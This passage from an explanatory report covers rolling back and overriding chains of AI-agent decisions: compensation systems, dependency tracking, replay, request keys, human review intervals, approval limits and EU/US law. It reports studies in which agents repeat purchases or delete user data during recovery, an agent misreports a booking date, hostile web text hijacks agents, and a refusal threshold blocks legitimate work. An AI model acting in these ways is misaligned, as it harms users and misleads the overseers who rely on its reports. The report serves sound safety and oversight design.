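3. If there is none, it goes back through the log and compensates for the completed calls, starting with the latest.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that later steps do not rely on a cancelled booking.

RAC gets each compensation from one of three sources. The agent's developer may have specified it, or the tool's maker may have stated in the tool's description that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight". If neither has, a language model chooses one. Relying on the tool's maker seems the most practical option for a large organisation, since the people who built a booking tool probably know best how to cancel a booking, and they have to write it down only once.

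A compensation can fail, for example because the airline refuses to cancel a flight. RAC then logs the error and reports it to the user. In the published algorithm, the rollback also stops there, so any earlier steps not yet reversed remain in effect. If the flight was the last of three bookings and its cancellation fails, the user still has all three bookings.

A missing compensation is more dangerous, because RAC then treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless commands, such as printing, would not cause errors. But the rule also applies to irreversible actions. If the retailer's advertising tool had no cancellation command, RAC would skip the advertisements and could still report a complete rollback.

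In simulated telecom customer service, SagaLLM succeeded in 100 percent of runs and RAC in 99 percent, but a run also counted as a success if the system left everything unchanged and handed the customer to a person. SagaLLM completed only 2 percent of the requests, while RAC completed 99 percent. In a scheduling task, SagaLLM kept making new plans after a machine broke down permanently. With no limit on its effort, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it abandoned the task.

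In the test closest to an override, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and agents without a compensation system in none. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed in all three runs. There were too few runs to rank the systems, but they show that even a short rollback was unreliable. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because its published code did not work for Perera and colleagues, who had to repair it.

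A developer can also check whether an action can be undone before allowing it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the weakest step determines the score of the whole sequence. The system refuses any action that scores below 0.8. This helped weaker models with airline tasks but often prevented stronger ones from doing their work. For one of the larger models, the average score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. The benchmark measured completed tasks, so it does not show how much harm the refusals prevented.

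All of this would help the retailer only after someone noticed the error. RAC and SagaLLM normally start a rollback when a step fails, but the retailer's order succeeded, so a person would have to start it. RAC's current version would then reverse everything in the log, including any correct order the same agent had placed in the meantime.

### Record which decision used which output

To reverse only the affected steps, staff need to know which ones used the wrong output. A chain can record this as it runs, by giving every output an identifier and storing with each decision the identifiers of the outputs it used. The retailer's records might show that order 17 used forecast 4, that booking 9 used order 17, and that price change 3 used both the order and the booking. A correction could then work as follows:

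1. The buyer marks forecast 4 as wrong and enters 1,000 units.
2. The software follows the records and lists the order, the booking, the price change and the planned advertising.
3. It recalculates the decisions that have not yet become commitments, such as the advertising.
4. It sends the commitments to the people who can cancel or renegotiate them.

An order for batteries that used a different forecast would not appear on the list.

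Cordon and SagaLLM both keep records of this kind but collect them differently. Cordon gives each tool result an identifier and adds a link when a later step uses it. SagaLLM also stores the model's reasoning, including its reasons for a decision and the alternatives it considered. This could help a reviewer understand the decision, but a model's explanation may leave out what influenced the decision. Links that the harness records are therefore probably a better basis for a correction.

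Even those links are imperfect when the agent is a language model, because it can draw on anything in its context. If the pricing agent read the forecast an hour ago and now sets a price without referring to it, a record of explicit uses will omit the forecast even if it affected the price. A record of everything the agent had read would include the forecast, along with many outputs that had no effect.

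Such records are rare, and *Always-On Agents* suggests why. Developers have usually built and tested agents to start each task afresh. If an agent forgets everything after each task, its developer has little reason to ask which later decisions will depend on its results. That question matters once agents keep information between tasks, but research has concentrated on how they store and find it. The survey found studies of how to revise a stored item, but not of how to update everything derived from it.

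Condensed memory makes tracing even harder. An agent may replace a long record with a summary that keeps the general meaning but drops the identifier or date needed to trace a decision, and the agent can still do well on a memory test. The survey is meant as a map of published research rather than a complete count, so some companies may keep better records than the literature suggests.

### Rewind, repair and replay

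Restoring an old copy of a database removes an error, but it also erases everyone's later work. Brown and Patterson built an email system that avoids this loss by running the later work again after the repair (*Undo for Operators*, 2003).

Suppose an administrator installs a spam filter at nine in the morning. She has set it up wrongly, so it discards invoices and lets some spam through. At noon she discovers the mistake:

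1. **Rewind.** The system restores all its stored data to a moment before nine, including the mail software and the operating system.
2. **Repair.** The administrator corrects the filter. She can make any other change she likes, and could even replace the mail software.
3. **Replay.** The system again processes every message that arrived after nine and every action that users took.

Replay works because a separate program in front of the mail server logs what people asked for, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", rather than what the server did. If the log recorded the server's actions, replay would discard the same invoices again.

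Some users will already have acted on what they saw in the morning. The system handles these cases differently depending on what they saw and did:

| What happened before the rewind | What the system does during replay |
|---|---|
| The filter discarded an invoice that nobody had seen. | It delivers the invoice without comment. |
| A user read a spam message that the corrected filter now removes. | It leaves a note in the mailbox that explains why the message has gone. |
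| A user read a message and deleted it, but the repair has changed what the message said. | It cancels the deletion and tells the user, who can decide again. |
| A user saved a message to a folder that no longer exists. | It creates a replacement folder under "Lost&Found". |
| The server rejected a message, and the sender has received the final notice. | It does not deliver the message, because the sender may already have done something else. |

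To make the last case less common, Brown and Patterson delay the final rejection notice, typically by four hours. The sender immediately receives a provisional notice that the system will keep trying. An administrator who corrects the error in that time can still have the message delivered.

The third case is a small version of the retailer's problem, because a later decision depended on information that has since changed. Because the system cannot determine why the user deleted the message, it cancels only later actions that would destroy or overwrite something and leaves the user to resolve the rest.

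Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated load of 10,000 users. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original work, so half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes to replay. With 500 users, replay ran 29 times as fast. The tests used 2003 hardware, and much of the delay came from opening a new connection for each action. Replay would still take longer the later a mistake was discovered. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether the system helps administrators recover better from mistakes.

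Email is also a favourable case because the system stores incoming mail, so the worst result of an inconsistency is usually a confused reader, and it is easy to send an apology. Brown and Patterson did not attempt "unsending e-mail on the Internet". If the retailer rewound its five programs and corrected the forecast, replay would keep the week's entries for other products and produce an order for 1,000 units, but the supplier would still have the order for 6,000.

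### Why replay is harder with a language model

The mail server usually handles the same request the same way unless the repair has changed something, but a language model may not. *ACRFence* points out that small rounding differences in the processors can make a model produce different text from identical input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Replaying the retailer's week could therefore change the battery order too, even though the battery forecast was right. Staff would have to work out which changes came from the correction and which were accidental.

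Replaying the model's recorded outputs would keep the battery order unchanged but also reproduce the wrong decisions. A sensible replay would probably reuse the recorded outputs of unaffected steps and rerun the model only where an input has changed. This requires the dependency records described above.

An agent restored to an earlier state can pay twice if it gives the repeated payment a new reference number. In a test for *ACRFence*, an agent transferred money through a simulated bank and then crashed. The test harness restored it to a state saved before the transfer, and the agent paid again under a new reference number. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. *ACRFence* also found reports of repeated actions or similar faults in 12 widely used agent frameworks and coding tools.

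A restore can also bring back a used approval. In the same study, an agent regained a single-use permission it had already used. A service that checked only whether the permission was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while a service with its own list of used permissions rejected it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) therefore keeps the record of an approval where a restore cannot delete it. In its example, an agent compares two suppliers and buys one laptop for a school. The rules allow only one approval and one payment, however often the agent returns to an earlier state.

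Agents also repeat actions without a restore. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent's program failed after making some of its changes. The agent typically rewrote the program and ran it again, including the parts that had already worked. The agent took a harmful action during recovery in 30 of 143 such cases, an estimated 24.6 percent after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated an action, such as a purchase. In others, it deleted a user's data or ordered the wrong product. The agent had not corrected the harm by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases.

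Almost all these cases came from a simulated shopping application. Harm was less common among models from 2025 and 2026 (12 of 82 cases) than among older ones (18 of 61), but 77 of the 82 cases came from a single small model, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

### Request keys and logs of completed effects

The usual defence against double payment is a request key, a unique code that the sender attaches to a request. The service stores its response under that key. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored response instead of paying again.

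*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a bank transfer. In the main test, the service made the change, but its confirmation never reached the agent. Two small models that simply tried again produced a duplicate in 53 percent of runs. Two larger commercial models did no better, recovering correctly in only 21 percent of the runs they could complete without the fault. Request keys raised this rate to just 33 percent, because only some services recognised them. When the researchers added support to every service, the recovery rate rose to 97 percent, with no duplicates.

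The timing of the failure also mattered. Sah and colleagues compared four methods on four multi-part tasks, with failures at three points, again using the commercial models. The table shows three of the methods. The fourth, a log of changes kept on the agent's side, did about as well as trying again.

| When the failure occurred | Try again | Try again with a request key | Check what happened, then try again |
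|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77% recovered | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Checking first worked well when the service could show whether it had finished. Failures partway through were harder to handle. In one of the four tasks with such failures, the agent saw that a new version of a service was already running and completed the remaining step. In the other three, it either could not see what had happened or had no permitted way to repair it. All 12 tasks were simulations with one fault per run, so a real chain with several faults could do worse.

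A key works only if the repeated request carries the same key as the original. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, the model created its own keys and tended to create a new one when it repeated an action. Harmful actions occurred in six of 17 runs without keys, in five with them, and in seven when the harness forced every change through the key system. The harness should therefore create and store the keys.

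The system could calculate each key from the content of the request, so that two identical orders have the same key. On the recorded runs, this would have recognised every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the system compared requests. But in 30 runs it would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. The method also cannot recognise a wrong order that the agent places for the first time.

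Request keys prevent accidental repetition of the same request, but they don't make a corrected order replace the original, as an override requires. If the retailer corrects its forecast and replays the chain, the new order is for 1,000 units. Its content differs, so it gets a new key, and the supplier may add it to the earlier order for 6,000 units and deliver 7,000.

*ACRFence* proposes keeping a log of completed effects. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent receives the old response and the action is not repeated. If it differs in substance, the system blocks it, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. The retailer's staff would see the accepted order for 6,000 before the new one went out, and could ask the supplier to amend it. The researchers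 have not built this defence yet, and the second model could make mistakes.

The agent also needs the right memories after a restore. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes a method that keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt but treats facts that depended on the undone actions as past records that need rechecking. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. In a commercial chain, however, some of those facts are still true. Restoring the retailer's software does not undo the supplier's acceptance, so the restored agent should start with a list of open commitments.

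### The four designs in the retailer's chain

In the table's example, staff discover the wrong forecast on Thursday. By then the order, the freight booking and the price cut are in effect but the advertising is not, except in the first row, where the order and everything after it are still waiting for release.

| Design | Effects it would prevent | Effects it would restore or offset | Effects it would leave |
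|---|---|---|---|
| Delay commitments | The order, booking, price cut and advertising, if someone rejects them before release | The planning data, by discarding the private copy | Anything the retailer has already released |
| Register compensations | None, unless it also refuses steps without a compensation | The price, and the order and booking if the supplier and carrier agree to cancel | Fees, completed sales and any step without a working compensation |
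| Record dependencies | The advertising, if the software holds back decisions that used the wrong forecast | None directly, but staff get a list of what to correct | The order, booking, price cut and sales, until someone acts on the list |
| Rewind, repair and replay | The advertising, if the program no longer chooses it with the corrected forecast | The forecast and the price, while keeping the week's other work | The accepted order, the booking and completed sales, which need compensation |

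## Where should human review go in a chain?

A rollback requires someone to notice that the forecast is wrong. Nobody can closely examine every step of a busy chain, so designers have to decide where it should pause for human review. They can put review points after every step, at fixed intervals, just before commitments, or only at the end.

### A simple model of the review interval

The following model is only an illustration, with invented figures. A person reviews the chain every *k* steps, and each review costs *c*. Each step introduces an error with probability *p*, and each later step that builds on the error costs *r* to reverse. On average, an error occurs halfway between two reviews, so staff have to reverse about *k*/2 steps. The cost per step is then about

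*c*/*k* + *prk*/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*k* = √(2*c*/(*pr*)).

With *c* = $20, *p* = 1 percent and *r* = $10, the best interval is 20 steps.

| When a person reviews | Review cost per step | Reversal cost per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | $20.00 | $0.05 | $20.05 |
| Every 10 steps | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
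| Every 20 steps | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Every 40 steps | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Only at the end of 100 steps | $0.20 | $5.00 | $5.20 |

The last total is too high because a step that follows two errors needs reversing only once. The corrected total is about $3.90. Reviewing twice as often as is ideal, or half as often, raises the cost by only a quarter, so a designer can misjudge the error rate by a factor of four and still choose a reasonable review interval.

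Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a similar law in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* for agents whose work is checked automatically. Their agent repeats the whole interval after a failed check, so the 2 disappears from the formula. They tested the law on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, of which the model got about 5 percent wrong. When a check cost as much as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the cheapest interval they tried was 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, as predicted.

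Those checks caught every error, but human reviewers miss some. Suppose each review independently misses half of the errors present. An error then survives one review on average and affects another *k* steps, so the last term becomes 1.5*prk*. The best interval between reviews falls to about 12 steps, at a cost of $3.47 a step.

It is optimistic to assume that reviews catch errors independently. If an employee misses the wrong forecast because the screen shows only the order, a second review of the same screen will probably miss it too. Adding the forecast to the screen would help more than adding reviews. Shorter intervals between reviews also mean more requests, and approval fatigue may then cause people to miss a larger share of the errors.

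The effort a review takes may also depend on its length. Zhao and colleagues show that if checking twice as many steps takes twice the effort, the agent should check every step, because waiting saves nothing. A human review usually has a part that grows with the number of steps to read and a fixed part, such as recalling what the chain is meant to do, and only the fixed part affects the best interval between reviews.

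### Review before costly commitments

The model fails when some steps cost far more to reverse than others. Reversing the retailer's order is free until the supplier accepts it, then costs $10,000. A review every 20 steps might come just after the supplier has accepted.

Suppose the next step is irreversible and would lose $5,000 if the chain contains an error, and nobody has reviewed the last 20 steps. With the same 1 percent error rate per step as before, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A review that catches half of such errors saves an average of 0.182 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $455 and costs $20. The review would be worth doing for any loss above about $220.

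The retailer's order is worth reviewing even though only two steps, the forecast and the draft, come before it. The chance of an error is about 2 percent, so the review saves at least $100 in cancellation fees on average.

Reviewing only before commitments would be a mistake in a long chain, however. An agent might spend 300 steps on a private draft that rests on a misunderstanding, and its user would lose all that work. It makes sense to combine the two rules by reviewing the work before each major commitment and occasionally in between.

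The reviews in between can be unevenly spaced. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that identifies the most error-prone steps in an automated workflow and attaches automatic checks only to those. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks at fixed intervals of three, five or seven steps with checks triggered by signs of trouble. Even the best fixed interval cost substantially more per task than the triggered checks and was notably less accurate on web tasks. The checker was an AI model, though, and a person called in at irregular times may need longer to understand the situation.

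*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a step's priority for review should depend not only on the risk of error but also on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. The retailer's buyer has little reason to examine an advertisement that has already run, however likely it is to be wrong.

### A test of scheduled reviews

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared scheduled reviews with a single review at the end. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, people typically went back to the beginning and read forward until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent what to correct and waited while it repeated the rest. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the fastest review schedule from the agent's error rate and the time each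 of these activities takes.

They tested the schedules with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers planted one error in each of the compared runs. Scheduled reviews reduced the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5 percent. Most of the benefit came from early errors:

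| Position of the error | Change in completion time with scheduled reviews |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% shorter |
| Middle | About 2% shorter |
| Late | 4.5% longer |

The average time saving would presumably be smaller in ordinary use. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and the extra reviews would only slow those down. They also measured only time, so the results do not show how much scheduled reviews would save when an error leads the AI to send an email or spend money.

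The advantage of early review may carry over to longer chains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed agent runs and found that the error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. The retailer should therefore probably have someone review the forecast before any agent acts on it.

More accurate agents need fewer reviews. In a simulation of a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues' program scheduled a review after almost every step when the agent got 70 percent of steps right, but only one, at the end, when it got 99 percent right. When four consecutive steps were less reliable than the others, the program concentrated its reviews there.

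### What companies do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of 60 systems in production or pilot use, 68 percent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. In interviews, developers said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took too much time. Customer-facing systems often required approval at critical steps.

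In the simple model, reviewing every ten steps would be best if agents got 4 percent of steps wrong instead of 1 percent. A 4 percent error rate is plausible for 2025, when Pan and colleagues collected their data. But their survey doesn't show whether the companies' practices worked. Some respondents also came from the researchers' networks, and companies may let today's better models run longer.

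Some of the teams had an AI model rate its confidence in each output. They sent the outputs it rated low to experts, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the model may be confident and wrong.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review such a method would require. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a person would review the answer, and tested it on the other half.

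GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to reach a reliability target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in only 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its wrong answers than GPT-5.4's was to its own. The exact difference depends partly on chance, because the systems used a limited set of confidence values and both overshot the target.

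Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of the cases right, but no one reviewed them. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 would have needed reviewers who were right about 81 percent of the time. A company that has never measured how accurate its reviewers are therefore cannot know whether such a system meets its target.

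The study also placed its only review point at the end of each case. This is reasonable for an audit of old records, since nothing happens until someone reads the answer. In the retailer's chain, the supplier would have accepted the order before the review.

### Does classifying actions reduce the number of requests?

If human review belongs before actions that are hard to undo, a system that recognises which actions are reversible should be able to take those without asking for approval. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted how often different rules would have required approval in 1,209 harmless runs. In another 29 runs, hostile text had led the agent to carry out an attacker's instructions, and they counted how many of those actions each rule would have held for approval.

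| Rule for requiring approval | Requests in harmless runs | Attack actions held |
|---|---|---|
| Only severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Reversibility class, with opening a web page treated as a possible leak | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of some files | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |
| Reversibility class, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 of 29 |

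The classification did not reduce the number of requests. With web pages treated as ordinary reading, it performed almost exactly like the plain rule covering any action that changes something. The better result against attacks came entirely from treating web pages more strictly. Saving copies first made hardly any difference, because only one action in the harmless runs qualified.

The tasks may partly explain this, since an agent that edits hundreds of private files would take far more restorable actions than one that changes customers' bookings. The replay also treated every request as approved, so it does not show how people would have responded.

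The rules required approval for every compensable action. Waghmare and Sufi's proposed policy also allows a budget approved in advance, which would let an agent make small refunds or bookings without asking each time, but they did not include one in the replay. Such a budget could remove most of the retailer's approval requests for routine orders, though nobody has measured the effect.

### What the reviewer needs to see

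*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that someone supervising an agent must keep its goals, current state and earlier actions in mind, and that existing interfaces do little to help. A complete log does not solve this. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants found long lists of steps disorienting, and scheduled reviews reduced the time per review by 38 percent because each one covered less.

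A review screen should show at least the inputs behind the proposed action, the steps that will depend on it and the next commitment. The retailer's buyer might see this:

| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Order 6,000 units |
| Inputs | Forecast: 6,000 units. Sales in the same period last year: 1,000 units |
| Steps that depend on it | Freight booking, price cut and advertising |
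| Next commitment | Supplier's acceptance, expected within ten minutes. Cancellation would then cost $10,000 |

The comparison with last year's sales probably matters most, because it comes from outside the chain. All the other entries are consistent with the wrong forecast.

The screen should take its information from the systems the agent has changed, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, the most common error was a mismatch between the agent's account and the system. One agent reported choosing 4 July for a hotel booking, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

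Some evidence from AI reviewers suggests that giving a reviewer less material can work better. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), reviewers that saw only the agent's changes improved its results by 21.2 points, while those that saw the whole run improved them by 13.2. The gap narrowed to about two points when reviewers also had to inspect the result visually. People read differently from language models, but they are hardly better at reading long logs.

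### Who may stop, release and reverse

A review point is of little use if the reviewer, like Michigan's debt collectors, has no authority to act.

More people can have the right to pause a chain than to restart it. A mistaken pause before the retailer's order goes out causes a short delay, whereas a mistaken release can cost $10,000. The retailer could therefore let anyone in purchasing, freight or marketing pause the chain before its next commitment, but let only the buyer release the order. The pause button should bring the chain to the safe state the retailer defined in advance.

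Reversal involves several departments, so one named person should coordinate it, with a deputy for absences. For example, the marketing manager should not restore the old price until the buyer knows whether the surplus units are coming.

Reviewers can also spoil correct results. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers. One reviewer that could overrule freely corrected two errors but spoiled seven correct results. When it had to provide evidence first, it corrected one error and spoiled nothing. A second reviewer corrected six and spoiled four when it could overrule freely, but the evidence requirement prevented it from changing any outcome. Such a requirement may block good changes as well as bad ones. The retailer could accept a hunch as a reason to pause an order but require a sales figure before anyone changes the quantity.

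### Limits on amount and speed

A limit can stop an unusual action even if nobody understands what caused it. If the retailer's agent can order up to 1,500 units by itself, the order for 6,000 waits for the buyer to review it. A genuine Christmas order above the limit would also need one review.

Limits on speed give people time to notice errors that are too small to trigger a limit on amount. Suppose an agent pays customers refunds of up to $50, and staff need three hours to notice a fault and stop it. The largest possible loss is the maximum refund multiplied by the number of refunds per hour and the hours until the stop:

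| Refunds per hour | Largest loss in three hours |
|---|---|
| 20 | $3,000 |
| 2,000 | $300,000 |

A limit on each action is not enough, because an agent could split the retailer's order into six orders of 1,000 units. The retailer also needs a limit on the total per day or week, and it has to cover all the agents that can order the product. Software must enforce it, too, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit. (The law now requires automatic limits for some kinds of trading.)

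Slowing an agent down often does little harm. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66 percent of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. A ten-minute delay before each order would hardly inconvenience the retailer, but it helps only if someone is available to review the order in that time.

### Seeded errors and reversal drills

An employer can directly measure how much its reviewers notice by planting errors. If the reviewers catch 20 of 40, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 35 and 65 percent.

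The result can be used directly in the model. If reviewers catch 90 percent of errors instead of half, the best interval between reviews rises from 12 steps to 18, and the cost falls from $3.47 to $2.21 a step. Better screens or more rest for the reviewers would be worth up to $1.26 a step if they produced that improvement.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. Zhou and colleagues copied theirs from actual agent failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item, and placed them at different points in the task. They also included a run without an error so that participants would not expect one every time. An employer should plant errors much less often than Zhou and colleagues did, because people look harder than usual when they expect an error. The harness must also block each planted error before it becomes a commitment, in case the reviewer approves it.

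Such tests can also reveal why people miss errors. In 5 of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants failed to identify an error. In two of these, it was unclear whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

A reversal drill tests how well staff can undo an error after someone catches it. The retailer could run its chain with a test supplier, let a wrong forecast through, and ask the staff to undo its effects. It would record how long they took to stop the chain, which effects they missed, and whether they erased any correct work. A drill would have shown PocketOS that its newest usable backup was three months old.

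The drill gives the retailer an estimate of *r*, the cost of reversing each step. The estimate will probably be too low, because a test supplier agrees to every cancellation.

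## What does the law require?

Hardly any law requires an ordinary retailer to have a person review its forecasts or to be able to undo its orders. Such duties apply mainly where automated decisions affect people's rights or safety, or could disrupt a financial market. The table compares the main rules by the form of override they require.

| Rule | Reject beforehand | Stop | Reverse | Downstream decisions |
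|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk AI) | Yes | Yes | The output only | Only for some biometric systems |
| EU data protection, Article 22 (automated decisions about people) | Bans some decisions | No | The person can often contest the decision | An earlier score can count as the decision |
| EU data protection, Article 19 (corrected data) | No | No | No | Recipients must hear of the correction |
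| US Rule 15c3-5 (stockbrokers) | Automatic limits | Not expressly | No | No |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Automatic limits | Yes | Exchanges, in exceptional cases | No |
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | No | No | Some errors by individuals | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists two powers that amount to an override:

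- The people who oversee the system must be able to decide against using it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
- They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

The power to reverse an AI system's output under Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't extend to what others have already done with that output. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rates a customer as a bad risk, and a second program lowers the customer's card limit because of that rating. Article 14 requires that a clerk be able to reverse the rating, but it doesn't require anyone to find the lower card limit or undo it.

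The duty also assumes that the clerk intervenes in time to reverse the action. A comment in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a forum hosted by the Commission, points out that ordinary records can prove that someone overrode an output, but far fewer can prove that the action was still reversible at that moment.

One part of Article 14 requires human review between an AI system's output and any decision based on it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

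Organisations that use a high-risk system must themselves suspend it if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow its instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which the parties inform each other but not the order in which they act, and that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

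None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the standards that companies need in order to comply were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

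Systems already in use by then are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. A bank could therefore keep an older scoring system for years without giving anyone the powers in Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Even then, the Act would not cover some of the worst chains. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and that probably describes both Michigan's fraud system and Knight Capital's trading software.

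### One credit score under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to automated processing of personal data, with or without AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

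Suppose Lena applies for a loan. A credit agency's records wrongly show that she never paid a €900 bill, and its software gives her a score of 61 out of 100. The agency sends the score to her bank, a phone company and a landlord. The bank refuses almost everyone who scores below 70.

Article 22 alone might not help her. The bank could argue that an employee signed the refusal, so the decision was not solely automated. The agency could argue that it only supplied a number and did not make the decision.

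The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A rejected loan applicant had asked how SCHUFA calculated their credit score, but SCHUFA treated the details as a trade secret. The court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation that only the agency could give. According to the referring German court, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was low.

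Lena's score therefore counts as a decision by the agency, because the bank draws strongly on it. The agency needs one of the three exceptions to produce the score. If it relies on the contract or her consent, she can demand that a person at the agency look at her case.

The ruling is unusual because it defines a decision by its effect on the next one, which suits chained decisions well. But it gives no threshold for "strongly", so if the landlord weighs the score against Lena's salary, references and rental history, the score may not count as a decision about the flat. The case also involved only one link, from a score to a contract, so it did not settle whether the same reasoning would apply further back, for example to a company that supplies an estimate that the agency uses to calculate its score.

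Lena can also have the false record corrected. Article 19 then requires the agency to tell every recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If she asks, the agency must also tell her who the recipients are. But the bank, the phone company and the landlord received only the score, so the correction will help her only if the agency recalculates the score and sends them the new one.

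Article 19 does not oblige the recipients to decide again:

| Recipient | What it did with the score of 61 | What the correction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Refused the loan | Lena can reapply, or contest the refusal if it was solely automated. |
| Phone company | Demanded a €200 deposit | It has the right score, but Article 19 does not make it return the deposit. |
| Landlord | Let the flat to someone else | Nothing. Lena might claim compensation from the agency. |

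Each recipient must keep its own data accurate, and if it corrects data it has passed on, it must inform its own recipients. A correction can therefore travel along a chain, but only if every organisation complies and still knows where it sent the data. The retailer could not use these rules, because a sales forecast is not data about a person.

### Trading rules

Financial regulators have the most developed rules for stopping automated decisions. US Rule 15c3-5, under which the SEC penalised Knight Capital, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not mention a kill switch, but a broker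 that could not shut off a faulty system would struggle to comply.

The EU's rules are more explicit. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must have:

- limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages it sends
- a counter that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on
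- alerts within five seconds of an unusual event
- a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on every market to which it is connected
- records that show which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order
- a way to shut its systems down without disrupting the market.

The counter is aimed at the kind of error that ruined Knight, whose software kept repeating an order it had already filled. Requiring a designated employee to restart the system also establishes who may decide that it is safe to continue, which most AI rules don't specify.

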